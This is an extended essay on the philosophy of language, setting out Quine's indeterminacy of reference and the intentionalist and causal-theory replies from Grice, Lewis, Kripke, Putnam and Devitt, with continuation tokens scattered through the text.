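Quine could close the gap with the general principle that there are no facts beyond those that evidence could establish. Soames (1999), in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference*, points out that this principle would rule out facts in physics as well as facts about reference, because Quine believed that the evidence leaves every substantial scientific theory open. This would contradict Quine's insistence that language is a special case.

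Soames also asks what counts as behaviour. Quine's evidence consists mostly of speakers' assents and dissents. If assenting to a sentence means judging it to be true, Quine has already used a notion from the psychology he wanted to avoid. If assent is just a sound or a nod, it is a less reliable guide, since people sometimes nod politely at things they don't believe. Quine took assent to be the outward gesture, and he could reply that a linguist who watches people talk and act over a long period will usually discover which nods were merely polite. That is a reasonable answer about evidence, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to discover beyond the gestures.

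Chomsky objected in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* that Quine had merely found underdetermination in another science. A physicist's data always fit more than one theory of electrons. Physicists choose the theory that explains the most, test it further and accept it provisionally, without concluding that there is no fact about what electrons are like. Chomsky saw no reason why a linguist shouldn't treat a theory of what speakers mean in the same way.

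Quine replied in 1969 that translation would remain open even given the whole truth about nature, including the parts that nobody will ever observe. Suppose two translators agree on a complete physics and know where every particle in the speaker's body is and how it will move. According to Quine, one can still say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits and the other that it refers to the complements of rabbits, without either being mistaken about nature. By contrast, if two physicists disagree about electrons, at least one of them is wrong about nature.

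This reply relies on Quine's physicalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought logic and a physical vocabulary could describe every real feature of the world. If two translators agreed on that description, he thought there was nothing left for them to be right or wrong about.

Quine holds that the whole physical truth leaves reference open, even though it includes the speaker's brain, where something might connect "gavagai" with rabbits. He compares speakers to bushes that a gardener has trimmed to the same outward shape, but whose twigs and branches may run quite differently inside. People whose nerves are connected quite differently can likewise speak the same language, because other people train only their outward performance. So no particular wiring is necessary for using the word "rabbit" correctly.

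Different brains might nevertheless share a more abstract pattern. Quine himself was sure that all of one man's perceptions that it is raining share a neural trait, however much the underlying events vary. He could add that this trait belongs with the whole sentence "It's raining" and doesn't show what any single word refers to. But a psychologist might find a process that tracks individual rabbits and becomes active whenever a speaker uses the noun "rabbit". A Quinean would then ask why the word must refer to the rabbits that this process tracks and not to their stand-ins. Chomsky's side would need an answer, but Quine could no longer say that the speaker's head contains nothing for a theory of reference to describe.

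Soames presses Quine on what it means for the physical facts to fix something. It might mean that two worlds alike in every physical respect could not differ in what people's words refer to. Physicalism is then plausible, but Quine has given no good reason to think that two physically identical worlds could differ in this way.

Or it might mean that someone who knew every physical truth could work out the rest by reasoning alone. It is much more plausible that reference fails this test. But the claim that genes are made of DNA probably fails it too, because reasoning alone from truths about particles may never tell us what "gene" means, and nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about what genes are made of.

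Quine's best reply is to ask his critics which physical relation between speakers and rabbits makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits, since there should be one if the physical facts settle what the word refers to. This is a fair demand, and causal theories of reference try to meet it. But the failure to meet it so far is weak evidence that no such relation exists. People knew that children inherit features from their parents long before anyone could describe the mechanism.

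### Reference in one's own language

The argument applies to English as much as to a newly discovered language. With a proxy function, I can translate English into itself so that your word "rabbit" refers to what I would call the complement of a rabbit. I can reinterpret my own words in the same way. In "Ontological Relativity" Quine saw that this might leave no difference between referring to rabbits and referring to rabbit stages, even in one's own case. He called that position absurd and looked for a way to avoid it.

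Quine's solution was that reference is relative. A surveyor can give a tree's position relative to a set of coordinates, but the tree has no position in itself. Likewise, we can say what the words of one language refer to only by using the words of a background language. If we then ask what the words of the background language refer to, we need another language to answer. In practice, Quine wrote, people end this regress by "acquiescing" in their mother tongue and taking its words at face value.

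*Pursuit of Truth* puts this more simply. To say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is to choose a translation manual that pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit". For one's own language, the obvious manual translates every word as itself. We can then say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever they are", and that "Boston" refers to Boston.

These statements are true, but they give no reason to prefer the ordinary assignment to its rivals. "Refers to" is a two-place predicate, and a proxy function reassigns it along with the other predicates, so "The word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" comes out true on every assignment. Quine would not regard this as a failure, because he thinks that once we take a language's words at face value, there is no further question about which assignment is the real one.

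Quine also does not claim that people fail to understand one another. If a woman asks her neighbour to feed Tabitha, and the neighbour puts down food for the cat, the request has succeeded. It also succeeds on the assignment that uses complements, because "feed" is reinterpreted along with "Tabitha". For Quine, communication goes well when conversation runs smoothly, people's replies and actions are often predictable, and what they tell us is coherent and plausible. Translation can succeed by the same standard, and he expected that even a linguist in the field would seldom notice the indeterminacy. He kept the argument about reference separate from his more conjectural thesis that good translations could conflict over whole sentences.

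Nimtz thinks the consequences are worse than Quine suggests. If every assignment is equally correct, then someone who praises Gene Kelly's dancing is talking about Mount Everest or Khrushchev's shoe as much as about Gene Kelly. The same would hold for her thoughts, so neither speech nor thought could single out anything in the world. Quine can reply that, relative to English taken at face value, she is talking about Gene Kelly. But this only explains how to translate her words. It doesn't restore what Nimtz thinks we would have lost, which is a connection she has with Gene Kelly and not with Mount Everest.

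Soames argues that reference relative to a manual is not what we ordinarily mean by reference. If I say that Maria's word refers to rabbits, my remark is about Maria. It could have been true even if I had never existed, and someone who has never heard of me or my language can believe it. Also, if reference were relative to a manual and I adopted a foolish one that translates her "rabbit" as "prime number", my remark that she refers to prime numbers would apparently be true.

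Quine might therefore allow only manuals that fit all of Maria's behaviour. But if my manual gets "rabbit" right and "dog" badly wrong, it fails this test, and my remark that her word "rabbit" refers to rabbits is false because of my mistake about a different word. Soames leaves open whether a Quinean can solve this problem. One option is to require only that some acceptable manual translates her word as "rabbit". But other acceptable manuals will translate it as "complement of a rabbit", so she would refer to complements as well.

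*Inscrutability and its Discontents* defends a position closer to ordinary speech, on which reference is inscrutable but "When I use 'rabbit', I refer to rabbits" is still true because of what "refer" means. This explains why the statement seems so obvious to English speakers. The position extends reference to other people's languages through translation. It doesn't answer Soames's point about Maria, since it still makes my language the standard for describing hers.

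Soames argues that Quine also undermines his own argument if he gives up the ordinary notion of reference. Quine must then give up the ordinary notion of truth too, because "Rex is brown" is true in the ordinary sense only if "is brown" applies to what "Rex" refers to. He can still say that "Snow is white" is true just when snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence of his present language. But physicalism is a claim about all the physical truths, including those his present language cannot express, so he can no longer state the physicalism that his argument requires.

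David Lewis suggested, in a seminar Soames taught in 1996, that an arrangement of particles could fix the other facts without a set of true sentences. Soames replied that we then have to explain how an arrangement fixes anything. The natural explanation is that a claim is true in every possible world with that arrangement, but this uses the notion of truth that Quine was trying to do without.

Soames works out a more modest position that Quine might have taken, on which our words do refer to objects but there is no fact about which ones. A Quinean who took this position would have to decline to call "'Gavagai' refers to this rabbit" either true or untrue. Soames doubts that physical facts could give rise to statements with this status, and Quine himself disliked truth-value gaps.

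A Quinean can also defend the argument as a proof by contradiction. On this reading, the Quinean assumes the ordinary notions of truth and reference, shows that they lead to an absurd result, and then abandons them. This removes the charge of inconsistency, but a proof by contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false. Anyone who is more certain that "rabbit" refers to rabbits than that behaviour exhausts meaning will reject the claim about behaviour.

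A critic could also accept Quine's premises but deny that his conclusion follows. If behaviour alone determines what "Rex" refers to, then "Rex" refers to whatever fits the way people use the name. By Quine's argument, the dog fits, and so do its complement and all its other stand-ins. The name then seems ambiguous, like the phrase "the moon of Jupiter", which fails to pick out a moon because Jupiter has many.

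The objection has some force because Quine, following Bertrand Russell, treated names as descriptions of this kind. "Rex barks" then means that exactly one thing is Rex and that it barks. If many things are Rex, the sentence is false, and so is nearly everything else we say with names. The critic concludes that the claim about behaviour must be wrong.

But this objection combines candidates from different assignments. On each assignment exactly one thing is Rex, which is the dog on the ordinary assignment and the dog's complement on the assignment that uses complements. So "Exactly one thing is Rex" is true on every assignment, and "Rex barks" is true on all of them if it is true on any. An ambiguous sentence such as "She is at the bank", by contrast, can be true on one reading and false on another.

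The critic may still ask which assignment applies when somebody says "Rex barks". Quine has to answer that none does and that the speaker doesn't need one to say something true, so he can't also say that she has singled out the dog.

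## The case that speakers' intentions fix reference

A woman who tells her neighbour "Rex barks" would probably be surprised to learn that she hasn't singled out her dog. She might reply that she was talking about Rex and expected her neighbour to realise it. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) and his followers built a theory of language around this idea. They hold that sounds and marks have significance only because people use them to let others know what they think. On this view, "rabbit" refers to rabbits because speakers use it to convey thoughts about rabbits and intend their hearers to recognise this.

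### Grice's analysis of meaning

Grice (1957) began *Meaning* by separating two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles only if the child has measles, but three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake and the bus is half empty. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice wanted to know what a person has to do to mean something as the conductor does.

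A man might leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe B is the murderer. He doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, and his plan depends on the detective not discovering his intention. So it seems that a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what she wants them to believe. But even that isn't enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to see that he intends this, yet he has only let her know that John is dead, not told her.

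Grice found the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious whether someone showed it to him or he found it by accident. If someone showed him a drawing of the same scene, he would have no reason to believe it unless he realised that the artist was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling.

The analysis that results has three clauses. A speaker S means something by an utterance if and only if S produces it intending

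1. a hearer H to respond in a certain way, for instance by believing that there is a rabbit nearby,
2. H to recognise that S intends this response, and
3. H's recognition of this to be part of H's reason for responding in that way.

The word "reason" in the third clause matters because a mere cause isn't enough. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as a sign that someone wants him to blush. The grunt causes the blush but doesn't mean anything, because blushing isn't within the man's control. Requests fit the analysis too, with an action in place of a belief. A policeman who stops a car by waving means something by the wave, but one who stops it by standing in its way need not mean anything.

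The three clauses mention intentions, beliefs and recognition but not meaning or reference. The British Academy's *Paul Grice* describes this as part of a "heroic" attempt to explain linguistic meaning in psychological terms alone. Grice would first explain what a person means on one occasion, and then use that to explain what words mean in general.

### From meaning to referring

A hearer who is to form the right belief has to know what it is about. The American philosophers Stephen Schiffer and Kent Bach extended Grice's approach to cover this. Schiffer held that "one cannot mean something without intending to be understood", a remark quoted by Devitt, in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*. Bozickovic (2001), in *The Semantic Insignificance of Referential Intentions*, explains Bach's view that the relevant intention is one the speaker expects her audience to recognise and rely on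 when they identify the object. In outline, then:

- S refers to an object o with an expression e if and only if S utters e intending H to think of o, partly by recognising that S intends this.

This definition concerns what a speaker refers to on an occasion. Maden (2020), in *The nature of referential intentions*, reports that Schiffer and Stephen Neale would define the semantic reference of a word such as "that", on each use, as whatever the speaker refers to with it. Bach denies that such words have semantic reference and says only speakers refer with them. Elmar Unnsteinsson's *Talking About* (2022) also defines referring through Gricean intentions. He adds that referring works properly only if the speaker isn't confused about which object is which, unlike the passer-by who shouts "Smith" at Jones.

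Quine's example, "gavagai", is a general noun, which applies to many things and keeps the same reference from one speaker to the next. The natural way to extend the intention-based account to such a noun is to say that speakers intend their hearers to think of rabbits as a kind. Speakers must also share some practice that allows them to expect hearers to do so.

### Words that leave a choice open

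English has two nouns spelt "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use this ambiguity in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, which argues that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, believes it is the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge Sita's remark false. If it is false, her word "bat" referred to the animals, as she intended, even though her hearers had good reason to think it referred to the sports equipment.

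Suppose instead that Sita knows the object is one sort of bat or the other, but can't tell which. It would be odd for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window, although the sentence would be true on one of its readings. Apparently she has to mean one sort or the other. The exception is when she repeats a remark she has only overheard. In that case, "bat" means whatever the original speaker meant by it.

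Pronouns leave similar choices open. Most readers of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" will assume that Maya was wearing Maya's glasses. If they learn that Sita can't see far without her own red glasses, they will probably assume that Sita was wearing them. With a different background story, either woman could be wearing the other's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that only the speaker's intention could plausibly determine which of these the speaker has said.

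The sentences about the glasses don't establish this. Readers change their interpretation because of the background story, which hearers can know as well as the speaker does. So someone could hold that the speaker has said whatever it is most reasonable to interpret her as saying, a view close to Smit's notion of public reference. Grice treats the circumstances as evidence of what the speaker intends. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire presumably doesn't want a bicycle pump.

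Sita's mistake about the bat is better evidence for the intentionalist, because the reasonable interpretation differs from the intended one, and we seem to judge what she said by the intended one. But some people may not share that judgement. A defender of public reference might say that Sita meant something false, but that her words were true as her audience was entitled to take them.

### Why speakers can't mean whatever they please

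Grice's third clause keeps a theory on which intentions fix reference from implying that a word means whatever its speaker chooses. Under that clause, a speaker intends her hearer's recognition to play a part, and Grice thought she must therefore assume there is some chance that it will. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and claims to mean "a nice knock-down argument". He thinks a word means just what he chooses it to mean, but he has no reason to think that Alice will recognise what he means by "glory".

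Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the same limit to the sentence "There is something in the boot." In London, "boot" can refer to the storage space at the back of a car, and a speaker can easily mean that, but in Toronto it refers to footwear. They argue that Sita can't say the sentence to Canadians and mean the storage space, because she has no grounds for believing they could recognise her intention.

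This seems to conflict with their verdict on the bat, since Sita's hearers couldn't reasonably have recognised her intention either. The difference must lie in what the speaker can expect. Sita didn't know that everyone else could see the sports equipment, so she expected them to understand her. By the same reasoning, a Londoner who has just landed in Toronto and has never heard of the Canadian usage means the car, and her hearers misunderstand her.

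Grice's followers disagree about how strictly a speaker's expectations limit what she can intend. According to Devitt, Schiffer once held that nobody can intend to refer to a particular female with "she" without expecting the hearer to recognise which one. In one place Grice required only that the speaker not know that success is impossible. Devitt rejects even this requirement. A shipwrecked woman who believes she has no chance of swimming to shore may still set out to reach it, since she could be wrong and has nothing to lose. Likewise, a speaker who shouts for help in English to someone who almost certainly knows no English surely means that she needs help.

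Devitt prefers the psychological generalisation that the less people expect to succeed at something, the less likely they are to intend it. Humpty Dumpty is therefore very unlikely to intend Alice to take "glory" to refer to arguments. This explains why speakers rarely try to mean strange things. But even if Humpty Dumpty did form the intention, "glory" in English would still not refer to arguments, and explaining why requires an account of shared language.

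### From occasions to a shared language

To answer Quine, Grice's followers need an account of semantic reference as well as of what individual speakers refer to. Grice suggested that what an expression means in general depends on what people intend to achieve with it. The American philosopher David Lewis gave a more exact account of how this might work in "Languages and Language" (1975).

Suppose a roofer sees a tile slip and shouts "Ho!" The people below have never heard him use the word this way, but they see where he is looking and work out that he is warning them. The next time, he relies on them to remember. After a few weeks, everyone on the site shouts "Ho!" when something is falling, because they all expect the others to understand it as a warning. "Hey!" would have worked just as well. By then the shout has a meaning that doesn't depend on what any one worker intends, and an apprentice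 who shouts it at a passing pigeon is using it wrongly.

In Lewis's terms, the workers have a convention. He treated a language L as a function that pairs sentences with meanings, and he held that a community uses L if it has a convention of being truthful and trusting in L. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people are truthful in L if they utter a sentence only when they believe that what it means in L holds, and they are trusting if they believe what the sentences they hear mean in L. The conditions for the convention include these:

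- Everyone is truthful and trusting in L.
- Everyone believes that the others are.
- This belief gives each person a reason to be truthful and trusting in L as well.

Lewis also required that people prefer everyone to conform, that some other language would have served instead, and that all of this be common knowledge. His account explains how a sentence can have a meaning that no single speaker controls, and why a speaker can usually count on others to recognise her intentions.

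But the convention covers only whole sentences. The workers' practice settles that "Ho!" warns of something falling, but not whether the word refers to falling things or to their falls. English leaves reference open in the same way. For Lewis, the meaning of a statement is determined by the conditions in which it is true. As the proxy functions showed, "Tabitha is asleep" is true in the same conditions whether "Tabitha" refers to the cat or to the rest of the universe. So the two assignments belong to different grammars for what Lewis counts as one language. A grammar here is a set of word meanings and rules for combining them. People who are truthful and trusting in that language follow the convention whichever grammar we assign to it.

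Lewis recognised that a language doesn't determine the grammar that generates it. He wrote that he knew of no promising way to make objective sense of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language. Quine could accept all of this. Lewis's account of convention therefore supports the intentionalist only about the meanings of sentences, which Quine's argument about reference doesn't challenge.

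To explain what individual words refer to, intentionalists need to say more about speakers' minds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suppose that a speaker has a concept for each expression she understands, or two for an ambiguous word like "bat", and that these concepts model what each expression contributes to the truth of sentences. The convention could then be to use "rabbit" to express the concept of a rabbit. This would pick out one grammar, provided there is a fact about which concepts speakers have.

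Jackman raises another difficulty in *Convention and Language*. He argues that Lewis's account requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", which doesn't fit with what we take people to mean when we assume that they share a language. An example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows the problem. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said that elms are deciduous, he was talking only about elms. If his understanding of "elm" fits both trees, it is hard to see how he could be following a convention that ties the word to one of them.

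Swain (1985) suggests in *Reference and Intentions to Refer* that if intentions set the standard for using words like "elm" correctly, they are general ones, such as an intention to refer to whatever really belongs to the kind. Putnam could intend to use "elm" for the trees that other people call elms. This works only if some of those people can refer to elms without relying on others in the same way.

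### The reply to Quine

The intentionalist's reply to Quine can now be put as an argument:

1. People who say "There's a rabbit" normally intend their hearers to form a belief about a rabbit, and not about a rabbit part or the complement of a rabbit.
2. That they have this intention is a fact over and above their behaviour and their dispositions to behave. **(Quine rejects this premise.)**
3. What a speaker refers to with a word on an occasion depends on the belief she intends to convey with it.
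4. What a word refers to in a community's language is whatever its members conventionally use it to refer to.
5. So there is a fact about what "rabbit" refers to in English, even if everything that speakers say or would say leaves it open.

Quine could accept the first premise, taking English at face value, but he denies that it reports a further fact about the speakers.

Sita's remark about the bat does not support the premise Quine rejects. Everyone misinterpreted what she did, but her dispositions would have revealed her intention. If anyone had asked whether the thing in the window had wings, she would have said yes. The example shows that an intention can go beyond what hearers have noticed, which Quine can easily accept. To support the premise, the intentionalist needs an example of two speakers whose intentions differ although their dispositions are exactly alike.

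A better defence is that intentions help to explain behaviour. If the roofer shouts because he intends to warn people, his intention is presumably a state that produces the shout and is therefore distinct from it. Chomsky's comparison of linguistics with physics supports this. I think this makes it reasonable to believe in intentions as inner states, but it doesn't show that they are precise enough to concern rabbits rather than rabbit parts, which the argument also requires.

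The ambiguity cases don't supply this precision. When Sita says "bat", her intention determines which of two existing English meanings the word has. Swain calls this disambiguation and thinks speakers' intentions play a small part in it. She treats how expressions came to have possible referents as a separate question, and she rejects the Gricean answer to it.

A proxy function shows why disambiguating a speaker's words doesn't answer Quine. On the assignment that uses complements, one noun "bat" is true of the complements of flying mammals, and the other of the complements of pieces of sports equipment. Sita's intention still selects the first noun, and her remark is still false. "Boot" and "she" work the same way. Each example has the same result on every assignment, so none of them favours the ordinary assignment.

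Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to extend their conclusion from ambiguous words to all words. They point out that people could have interpreted any set of sounds in endlessly many ways, that conventions are arbitrary, and that a speaker needs suitable beliefs and intentions to connect her words with one set of conventions rather than another. This is a good argument that sounds don't mean anything by themselves. But they distinguish the conventions by what each one makes a word refer to, as when they say that "boot" refers to footwear in Canada. Quine asks what makes this description of the Canadian convention correct, when a description in terms of the complements of footwear would fit the same practice. The intentionalist has to answer that Canadians have footwear in mind.

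### Pointing at the wrong dog

Speakers often have several intentions at once, and these can pick out different objects. Suppose a man wants to introduce his dog Fido, who is playing beside another dog, Spot. He looks at Fido and says "That dog is Fido", but he points at Spot. He intends to refer to Fido, to the dog he is looking at and to the dog he is pointing at, and he wrongly believes that these are all the same dog.

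Suppose a man points at Spot with Fido in mind and says, "That dog is Fido." The American philosopher David Kaplan first held that the pointing gesture fixes what "that" refers to, which would be Spot. He later decided that the speaker's "directing intention" towards something he perceives fixes the reference, which would be Fido, and that the gesture only expresses this intention. Marga Reimer defended the gesture's role in fixing reference in 1991. In 1992 Bach argued that the intention that counts is the one the speaker expects his hearer to recognise, which is the intention to refer to the dog he is pointing at. The man can't expect his hearer to recognise an intention to refer to Fido, because "That dog is Fido" would then tell her nothing. So on Bach's view the man referred to Spot and said, falsely, that Spot is Fido.

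Bozickovic objects that a speaker can intend to refer to whatever he is pointing at only if he already takes his pointing to determine the referent. The gesture and the words would then determine the referent, and the intention would add nothing. This is a serious objection to Bach, because the intention Bach chooses seems to agree with the gesture however badly the speaker aims.

But gestures don't always pick out one thing. If Fido and Spot are curled up together, pointing may fit either dog. Bozickovic replies that a speaker who explains which dog he meant is providing a clearer gesture or a better description. This suggests that the speaker's original remark wasn't about either dog, although most people would say he had been talking about one of them all along.

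The gesture also depends on the word "dog" to direct the hearer to the whole animal rather than its ear. So even if Bozickovic is right about "that", his account assumes that "dog" already refers to dogs.

On Unnsteinsson's view, we don't have to rank the man's intentions. The man is confused, since he believes that the dog he is pointing at is Fido, so his act of referring isn't working as it should. Starting with speakers who aren't confused is reasonable, as a physiologist might start with healthy hearts, but we still want to know what the man said.

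Devitt thinks that conflicts like these show how little we can learn from intentions to refer. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that Jones is the mayor. In an ordinary sense, she intends to refer to the mayor when she says "Jones", but nobody would conclude that "Jones" refers to the real mayor. We have to decide which of her intentions matters, and Devitt thinks we need a theory of reference to do that.

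### Do speakers have such complicated intentions?

Devitt also doubts that people have the intentions the theory requires. Someone who intends to cycle to a museum must have the concept of cycling. Likewise, someone who intends to refer must have the concept of reference, yet three-year-olds refer to things without having that concept. Grice's later analysis is even more demanding. Its fifth clause requires the speaker to intend the hearer to think that she intends his response to depend partly on his recognising her intention. It seems unlikely that anyone who remarks on a rabbit has such a complex intention.

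Grice anticipated the worry and said he did not want to fill our conversations with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He pointed out that we ascribe intentions to people who haven't formulated any plan. If a man puts a cigarette in his mouth and reaches into his pocket, we assume that he intends to light it, even if he hasn't thought about matches. Devitt replies that Grice has no theory without these occurrences, because the complicated intentions were supposed to explain what it is to mean something.

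One response is to make the intentions simpler. On Maden's account, a speaker who intends to refer to an object intends to get the hearer to attend to it with her. This intention is part of the action itself and needn't exist beforehand. A small child who says "that" and points at a rabbit could have this intention without a concept of reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that a speaker's intention to assert something may consist in the fact that her thought explains what she says.

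This last suggestion is close to Devitt's own view, on which a speaker means something by expressing a thought, whether or not she wants anyone to understand it. People make notes and talk to themselves, and Devitt mentions witty people who would rather a dull companion missed the point. Some Griceans reply that a person making notes is communicating with her future self. That is plausible for a shopping list, but less so for someone muttering "To be, or not to be" in an empty room.

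Devitt is probably right that people can mean things without intending to communicate. But this doesn't help Quine much, because Devitt also holds that a speaker's mental state determines what she refers to. One could restate the reply to Quine with "the thought she expresses" in place of "the belief she intends to convey", but it would still need the premise that there is a fact about the speaker's mind beyond her dispositions to behave.

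### What makes an intention concern rabbits?

The simplest charge of circularity is that if "rabbit" refers to whatever speakers intend to refer to with it, the explanation uses the notion of reference it was supposed to explain. Grice's three clauses avoid this because none of them mentions reference. Maden's account also avoids it if we can explain attending to something together without mentioning what words refer to.

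Swain's objection is harder to answer. She argues that Gricean accounts of how words first acquired their referents either are circular or require people without language to have had implausibly sophisticated thoughts. The roofer could work out how his colleagues would interpret his shout, but he already had a language to think in. A defender of Grice can reply that the first speakers needed much simpler intentions, perhaps only to make others look where the speaker was looking. Such intentions might explain the first warnings and requests, but it is less clear that they could settle whether a word referred to rabbits or to rabbit parts.

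Devitt argues that if Stephen says "Grice is great" and refers to Grice because he intends to, we still need to know what makes his intention concern Grice and not someone else. He calls the intentionalist account incomplete until it explains this, but thinks the explanation would make the account redundant. Whatever makes the intention concern Grice would presumably also make Stephen's original thought concern Grice, and that thought would explain his reference without any further intention to refer.

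An intentionalist can accept that the account is incomplete. Grice tried to explain what words mean by appealing to what people think, and that could be progress even if the content of thoughts remains unexplained. But an incomplete account is a weak answer to Quine, who doubts that anything about a person could make the word "rabbit" refer only to rabbits.

*Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* compares two ways of completing the account. One is that an intention concerns whatever object played the right part in producing it. If someone mistakes a rock for a man and says something about "that man", he intends to refer to the rock, because seeing the rock led him to speak. The other is that an intention concerns whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker has in mind. This second view has trouble with a speaker who thinks of Columbus only as the first person to realise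 that the earth is round. The speaker is still thinking about Columbus, even though Columbus wasn't the first to realise this.

The Columbus example supports the appeal to causes, but Quine's rabbit example is a problem for it. A rabbit and its undetached parts have the same effects on a person who sees them, so we might know the whole causal story and still not know which of them she has in mind. Some philosophers conclude that she must use a concept precise enough to pick out rabbits. A Quinean will then ask what makes it a concept of rabbits and not of their parts.

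## The case that causes and natural divisions fix reference

Some philosophers agree with Grice's followers that "rabbit" refers to something definite, but they think the speaker's behaviour and intentions are not enough to determine what it refers to. In their view, its reference also depends on how the word reached her, or on which ways of grouping things reflect real similarities in the world.

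### Names and their histories

In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke asked how people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman could say only that he was a famous physicist. That description also fits Einstein, but when they say "Feynman" they still refer to Feynman. Kripke explained this by the history of the name. Feynman's parents named him, their friends picked up the name, and other people learned it from them, until someone who never met him was using it. She refers to him because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to him, even if she can't remember who she learned it from.

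Not every chain preserves reference. If a man hears about Napoleon, likes the name and gives it to his pet aardvark, he refers to the aardvark when he calls it "Napoleon". Kripke therefore required each new user to intend to refer to whatever the previous user referred to. This intention passes a name's reference on, but it doesn't establish what the name refers to in the first place.

In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) made a similar case for general nouns. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A woman on Earth and her double on the other planet would have been in the same psychological state and said the same things in response to the same stimulations. Putnam held that the woman's word "water" nevertheless referred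 to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, because those were the liquids in their surroundings.

If Putnam is right, dispositions to behave don't determine reference, and the first step of Quine's argument is false. Quine could deny that the two women's words differ in reference. He could also point out that the example doesn't rule out his stranger assignments. If "water" referred to the complements of bodies of liquid, the women's words would still differ, since one would refer to the complements of H₂O and the other to those of XYZ.

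To exclude complements, a causal theorist has to say which sort of causal connection fixes reference. A child learns "water" from people who point at the water in a basin, pour it and splash her with it. But the light, her eyes and the adults who teach her also help to cause her use of the word, and they all belong to the complement of the water in the basin.

### Cats and parts of cats

Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, raises a harder problem for his own side. He once had a cat called Nana, and he asks what made "Nana" the name of the cat rather than of a part of her or a stage of her life. As with Quine's rabbit, the causal chain leads back to all of these. Similarly, "cat" could have come to refer to felines or to mammals, since every cat is both. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because reference seems to depend on what the namer took the thing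 as.

Devitt and Kim Sterelny had suggested in a 1987 textbook that the namer must think of what she sees as, for example, an animal. That would rule out a tail as the referent, but a Quinean will again ask what makes her concept one of animals and not of their stages. Devitt now doubts that historical chains alone can solve the problem. He still thinks a solution is worth looking for, because he sees no good argument for Quine's assumption that only dispositions to verbal behaviour matter.

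Devitt also finds some support in how people behave. Suppose a woman sees Nana, thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her. If her words refer to cats, seeing Nana helps to explain the thought, and the thought helps to explain the stroking. Suppose instead that we assign the neighbour's dog Fido to "Nana" and all dogs to "cat". Her thought would then be about dogs, so seeing Nana wouldn't explain why she had it, and the thought wouldn't explain why she stroked a cat. Devitt concludes that reference is special among the relations between words and things because it helps to explain why people think and act as they do.

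This is a good reason to think the woman's word refers to cats rather than dogs, but a weaker reason to think it refers to cats rather than cat stages. When she strokes the cat, she also strokes its present stage. If she fills Nana's bowl the next day, a translator who favours stages can explain that she cares about later stages of the same animal.

### How to make any theory true

Putnam himself came to criticize the idea that causes fix reference. In the late 1970s he attacked what he called metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test scientists could devise, might be false. His model-theoretic argument is named after model theory, the branch of logic that studies which assignments of objects to words make a set of sentences true.

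A tiny theory about ghosts shows how the argument works:

- There is a ghost.
- Every ghost haunts something.
- Nothing haunts itself.

If the world contains only a cup, a spoon and a plate, we can make the theory true by letting "ghost" be true of the plate alone and "haunts" hold only between the plate and the spoon. Unlike a proxy function, which preserves every sentence's truth value, this assignment turns a false theory into a true one.

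Something similar is possible for any consistent theory, provided the world contains enough things. Logicians have proved that some assignment makes the theory true. If that assignment uses the wrong objects, we can replace each with a different object in the actual world.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, explains why someone might think that such assignments are correct. Suppose a detective uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. If he later decides that there were two murderers, he can introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together, and they will refer to whichever pair best fits his story. If every word of a language were introduced together in this way, the words would refer to whatever makes our whole theory of the world true. Some assignment would make it true unless the theory were inconsistent or required more things than there are, so the theory could be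 false only in those cases.

Lewis finds this conclusion incredible and infers that something besides fitting a theory must help determine what words refer to. Putnam didn't accept that reference is radically indeterminate either. As PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains, he thought we should reject metaphysical realism because it leads to this result.

### "Just more theory"

A causal theorist can reply that "ghost" doesn't refer to the plate because the plate didn't cause people's use of the word in the right way. Putnam dismissed this as "just more theory" because it only adds another sentence to the theory, such as "A word refers to what causes people to use it in such-and-such a way." We can reassign the word "causes" along with the others so that the new sentence comes out true.

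Lewis and Devitt both reply that Putnam has mistaken the causal theorist's requirement, which is that a word have the right causal connection with the thing it refers to. It isn't enough for a sentence about causes to come out true. Suppose a building regulation says that a beam must bear ten tonnes. A builder whose beam bears only five can't comply by using "tonne" to mean half a tonne, even though he could then truly say, "This beam bears ten tonnes."

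Putnam accused his opponents of begging the question. Lewis grants that a sceptic can always ask what the words in the latest answer refer to, and that no further answer will satisfy him. But the answer may still be true. This defence is convincing because, if causation does connect words with things, reinterpreting the word "causation" won't change that.

It does not show that causation fixes reference, and Devitt admits that more is needed. The word "cat" has causal connections with dogs as well as cats, so one could use the connections with dogs to define a rival to reference. Devitt therefore also appeals to the explanation of action.

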